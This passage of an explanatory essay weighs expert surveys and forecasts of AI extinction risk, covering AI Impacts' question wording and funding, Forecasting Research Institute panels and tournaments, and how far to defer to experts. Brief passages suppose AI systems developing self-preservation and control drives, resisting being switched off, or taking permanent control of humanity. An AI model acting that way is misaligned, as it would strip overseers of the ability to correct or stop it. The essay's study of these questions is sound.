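At least one prominent researcher declined to take part because of his opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he read the questions and declined because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. In 2024 Grace asked non-respondents why they had declined. Only twelve answered, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected such research to have.

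Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that busy senior people would be missing from the results, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were in fact only 69% as likely to respond as the average. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of risk, so their absence would make the field look less worried than it is.

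Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. The results therefore represent people who publish at technical venues better than they represent everyone who studies AI.

Across the three extinction questions combined, about 1,200 published AI researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. This count does not depend on who failed to reply.

### The effect of wording

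A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded. The largest one in the 2023 survey affected forecast dates. Respondents who were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked the same about every occupation, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

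An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the forecast dates for tasks and occupations should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon. Neither difference seems big enough to explain the gap.

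In both 2022 and 2023, the median probability given for extinction through loss of control of AI was 10%, while the median for extinction from AI in general was 5%. Yet the first can't be more probable than the second, because it is one way for AI to cause extinction. The gap is smaller than the medians make it look. Many people seem to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of them say 10% or higher. In 2023, 51% did so on the loss-of-control question and 47% on the general one, a difference that chance could produce.

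A more serious doubt is that answers may depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 experiment, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues cite a nearly millionfold gap for the risk from AI, and accept that a similar effect might influence their own respondents.

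Grace doubts that the format affects AI researchers' answers much. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who have thought hard about the subject, and so have more practice with small probabilities, give similar or somewhat higher numbers. But the graduates also wrote 5%, and similar people gave a minuscule number when the format changed to "1 in X". Perhaps many of them had no definite number in mind and took one from the format. The experiment doesn't show which answer was closer to what they believed, since the lightning example may have pulled estimates down as much as a percentage scale pulls them up. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates, but giving half of them the "1 in X" version would test whether the format affects them too.

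Dietterich complained that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. This is a fair criticism of the outcomes question, but the three extinction questions don't include the assumption, and their medians were no lower. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objected that the questions don't specify how extinction would happen. That makes the answers hard to interpret, although a question about one mechanism would leave out the others.

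The questions behind the 5% figure covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, but newspapers reported it as the chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% is literal extinction, and that researchers often seem to worry more about other outcomes.

### Who paid for the surveys

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the 2023 survey. In *Techdirt*, Weiss-Blatt compared AI Impacts studying AI safety to an anti-vaccine activist studying vaccine safety. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder. Grace adds that much of the survey's funding went to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to owe someone a biased result.

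That is a reasonable reply to the suspicion of cheating, but funders can also influence research by choosing what to pay for. A group more interested in copyright or discrimination would have asked different questions. The funding is a good reason to read the questions closely, which anyone can do because AI Impacts published them with the anonymized answers. Techdirt's criticism relied on the published data from 2022.

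Surveys by other teams are a better check on AI Impacts' results than arguments about motives. Grace and colleagues summarize a 2019 survey that asked a nearly identical question about outcomes. The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, less than half the 5% AI Impacts found. In another survey, in 2022, 36% of the language-technology researchers who responded agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Despite the lower 2019 figure, both results suggest that serious concern is common in the field.

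### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters in repeated waves. Superforecasters are people chosen for a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, whatever their field. In Wave 9, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

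| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Counting deaths is more precise than asking about "disempowerment". Splitting the forecast by scenario shows how much it depends on the speed of progress, but leaves no single figure to quote. A reader who thinks the slow and rapid scenarios are equally likely, and ignores anything in between, would get about 6% by 2100. One who thinks AI has already outgrown the slow scenario would rely mainly on the 10% forecast for the rapid one.

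The panel disagreed less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In the same institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters were far less worried than AI experts about extinction.

In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert on the LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario answers 30, and so does one who is only 51% sure. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its wording within weeks.

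The Wave 9 forecasts don't have this fault, because they are direct estimates of a catastrophe's likelihood. But the critics had also complained that even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress, and a co-author of the report replied that respondents only had to choose the best match. If progress could be slower than in that scenario, the experts might have given a figure below 2%.

A much more worried group answered a survey in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 people who let the organizers share their answers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%. Their views deserve attention because they have thought about the subject far more than most AI researchers. But many of them chose this work because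 they already believed the risk was high, and the survey can't separate the effect of that earlier belief from the effect of what they learned on the job.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 AAAI Fellows | March 2016 | Arrival of superintelligence | More than 25 years |
| 162 machine-learning authors | Summer 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI | 10% |
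| 1,321 AI authors | October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

These medians do not form a trend, because the surveys asked about different outcomes. If AI took permanent control and left everyone alive, that would count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey but not as a catastrophe in LEAP's. An engineered plague that killed a billion people would count in LEAP's survey if AI had caused it, but humanity would survive it. The safety leaders' question didn't mention AI, so their 25% also includes nuclear war and natural pandemics.

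## Who is an expert on AI risk, and how far to defer

Different groups of experts give very different estimates of the risk, so a reader has to decide whose opinion should count more. The main candidates are the people who build AI, the people who study its dangers, and superforecasters.

### What each group knows

People who build AI know what current systems can do and how they fail, sometimes months before the public does. They learn much less about politics or war from their work. Grace and colleagues warn that the people they surveyed are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Most also specialize in one branch of AI, which may not be safety.

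People who study AI risk have thought longest about the question itself, including how a system might come to pursue goals nobody intended. But they lack feedback, because nobody can check a prediction of extinction against events. Some people, such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, belong to both groups.

Superforecasters have had plenty of feedback. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts how the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year forecasting competition for a US intelligence agency in 2011. They picked the top 2% of their volunteers, put them in teams, and beat even the agency's own analysts. But those forecasters earned their record on clear questions with early answers, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that such questions leave out the messiness of real situations. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), AI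 programs now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, but researchers don't yet know how far that success carries over to other kinds. The same doubt applies to human superforecasters when they estimate the chance of extinction by 2100.

### Do the pioneers have special authority?

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun might deserve more trust than other people who build AI. The online essay *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* gives the best reason. When the three began, most AI researchers were trying to program reasoning with explicit symbols. They backed neural networks instead, kept working on them through years of little progress, and turned out to be right.

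The essay also gives reasons for caution about deferring to the pioneers. They chose neural networks because brains have them, but the networks probably succeed because they learn rich representations. Younger researchers now build the leading systems, and the pioneers did not foresee how fast AI would advance in the years before 2023. The essay concludes that the pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any individual expert deserves less weight on this question than on most others. One reader defended the choice of neural networks, arguing that the pioneers imitated the brain because it is so capable.

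Even if that defense succeeds, it can't settle the dispute about extinction. All three men made the same successful bet, which adds as much to LeCun's authority as to Hinton's and Bengio's.

### Does knowledge cause concern?

If people became more worried as they learned more about AI safety, that would be a reason to trust the people who are worried. Severin Field looked for this pattern in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their familiarity with several concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

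One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

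Another concept was scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people could instead read about safety because they are already worried. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023. Respondents who had thought a lot about the issue gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. The researchers warned that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned.

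Two other results in Field's survey count somewhat against the first interpretation. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None changed opinions significantly, but the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past them, about 22 per text, so the survey could have detected only a large effect. Also, 51% of respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most did not know the term "instrumental convergence". Some people evidently understand the idea without knowing its name, so the questions partly measured vocabulary.

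Both explanations are probably true to some degree, and this survey can't separate them. Only about a tenth of those who gave their profession were safety researchers, and most of these came from the fellowship program that funded the study. In a better test, randomly chosen researchers would take a full course on AI safety and answer questions again months later. Safety researchers would also study machine learning, which they knew somewhat less about than their colleagues.

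### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 superforecasters and experts together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, but debate barely changed their forecasts. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

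In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute again brought together the two sides, this time 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. After eight weeks, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals when humans arrived. The skeptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

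By mid-2025 reality had answered 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
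| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. These four results are closer to one test than to four, because a forecaster who expected slow progress would have missed them all. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did worse, for example, on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024. They expected $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

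The institute had also hoped to learn whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions were more or less worried about long-range risk. The correlations between accuracy and worry were all close to zero.

### Forecasts against events since 2023

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the next survey, in December 2024, the median forecast for solving one was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

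These dates come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scores 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

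People who fear AI have done fairly well at predicting its abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, examined a survey of 421 forecasters, three-quarters of whom put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, above 10%. The forecasters were close on most of the 2025 benchmarks. They underestimated leading AI companies' annualized revenue, expecting it to reach $16 billion by the end of that year when it reached $30.4 billion. But they overestimated public alarm. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

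People who worry about AI risk can also overestimate how fast AI will progress. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and rapidly becoming superintelligent. Two of its authors checked its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75% (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

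### Famous misses on both sides

Anyone who wants to discredit a particular expert can find a bad prediction:

- In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years. As a young man Yudkowsky had thought nanotechnology likely to wipe out humanity by about 2010. He had also expected his own small institute to build AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010.
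- In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within about five years. He has since admitted the mistake (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*).
- In January 2022 LeCun argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year.
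- In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

A list of someone's wrong predictions is a poor measure of their reliability, because whoever compiles it chooses what to include. Garfinkel's examples are still a reason to check Yudkowsky's arguments before deferring to his confident estimates, and LeCun's mistake is an equally good reason to do the same with his confident reassurance. LeCun's mistake may matter more for the current debate because it concerned the limits of language models, which he still cites as a reason for calm.

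### Why speed does not settle danger

People who underestimated AI's abilities are not necessarily underestimating its danger, because a person can expect very capable AI and still think that people will keep it under control. In the institute's 2023 project, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 150. The two groups disagreed about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

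Fast progress weakens one reason for calm, the belief that the danger is centuries away. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The skeptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the other group's 40%. Skeptics whose estimates for 2100 are low mainly because of timing should therefore raise them when AI progresses faster than forecast. Those who think AI will remain obedient have less reason to.

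### How much weight to give an expert

Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts:

1. The arguments they give, including how well they answer each other
2. Whether other experts agree
3. Their credentials and what qualified people think of them
4. Their interests and biases
5. Their track records

Most kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between experts don't favor either side of the AI debate. Both sides have excellent credentials, distinguished supporters and possible biases, and track records so far measure only skill at forecasting capabilities. That leaves the arguments, which are the hardest evidence for a novice to judge.

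The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that once a novice has identified a reliable authority, the authority's judgment should replace the novice's own reasons rather than add to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) explains the case for this view and its main rival, that expert testimony is one strong reason to weigh along with the rest.

Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a novice 60% of the time, with independent errors. They will disagree on 42% of the questions. If the novice always follows the expert, the novice is right 90% of the time. If the novice sides with their own opinion in half of the disagreements, their accuracy falls to 75%. This supports Zagzebski's advice about which answer to choose. But when the two disagree, the expert is right only 86% of the time (0.36 ÷ 0.42), so a novice who ignores the disagreement and stays 90%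 confident is slightly overconfident. A novice who weighs all the evidence reaches the same answer with more accurate confidence.

Lange's proposed limits on deferring to AI systems also suit human experts. Most of them match Walton's questions about whether an expert works in the relevant field, is trustworthy and agrees with other experts. Lange adds that people should hold back from deferring when they have evidence the authority probably missed. These limits rule out fully replacing one's own judgment with an expert's on AI risk, where authorities such as Hinton and LeCun disagree.

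In his 2007 essay "Argument Screens Off Authority", Yudkowsky argues that an expert's opinion is evidence because experts tend to hold beliefs for good reasons. Once a listener knows those reasons and can judge them, the expert's authority should add little. He allows that it still adds something when the listener can't check every step. That exception covers much of the AI debate. An outsider can follow the argument that a very intelligent machine might not want what people want, but can't easily tell whether a new training method would solve the problem. On that question, the opinion of someone who has tried such methods is still useful evidence.

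Gregory Lewis's 2017 essay "In defence of epistemic modesty" argues that people should give their own opinion no more weight than the opinions of others who are equally well informed. Lewis distinguishes the estimate a person would reach alone from the one they hold after considering everyone else's.

### Hinton's two estimates

Hinton has given both his own estimate and one that takes account of other people's views. In a 2024 interval he said that he thought the existential risk was above 50%, but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. After considering the opinions of everyone he knew, he gave 10–20%. He has called that range "just a wild guess" (TechSpot), and in another interview he said that "we don't know how to estimate the probabilities" (The Singju Post).

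Hinton shows epistemic modesty by giving an estimate of 10–20%, which already accounts for the views of people who disagree with him, presumably including LeCun. Averaging it with LeCun's estimate of less than 1% would count LeCun's view twice. Hinton's figure of more than 50% is the better one to combine with other experts' judgments, since it reflects his own view alone, while 10–20% is what he recommends believing.

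People quoting him tend to give only one of the two estimates. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* that quotes only the higher figure, while news reports usually quote the lower range.

### Pooling the estimates

There is more than one way to combine the tournament's estimates of 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from experts. The plain average is (0.38% + 3%) ÷ 2, or about 1.7%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are about 1 to 262 for the superforecasters and about 1 to 32 for the experts. The square root of 262 × 32 is about 92, which gives odds of about 1 to 92, or a probability of 1.1%.

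The plain average is closer to the higher estimate than the geometric mean is, because adding 0.38 to 3 changes the total very little. The geometric method counts ten times higher and ten times lower as equal differences. The choice of method matters more when estimates are as far apart as 50% and 1%, where the plain average is 25.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%.

Both calculations give the two groups equal weight, which is an assumption about whom to trust. A reader who thinks that superforecasters' skill carries over to distant and unprecedented events should stay near 0.38%, and one who thinks that knowledge of AI matters more, near 3%. The tournament's accuracy results don't favor either choice.

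### What disagreement implies

Faced with this split, a reader may reasonably suspend judgment about the probability, which is different from concluding that it is zero or 50%. Suspending judgment doesn't postpone any decisions, since companies keep building more capable systems while outsiders make up their minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the disagreement among experts is itself alarming. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* they argue that experts in a mature technical field don't differ this much about how a machine will behave. They say practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of catastrophe. Immaturity usually makes a field safer. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, for example, could not have built a bomb. AI lacks that protection because companies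 can train powerful systems without understanding how they work inside.

The argument is a sound reply to anyone who finds the lack of consensus comforting. It is weaker as an argument for a high probability of extinction, and Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this by granting that disagreement doesn't establish their book's thesis. If nobody understands these systems well, confident predictions of disaster are as doubtful as confident predictions of safety. Some of the disagreement is also about how governments and companies will react, which a mature science of AI would not settle.

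However, even a low probability can be alarming. Several skeptics in the institute's 2023 project considered their own low estimates worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die and a 25% chance. That goes too far, because a larger risk justifies larger sacrifices to reduce it. But both sides could support precautions that would be justified even at 1%.
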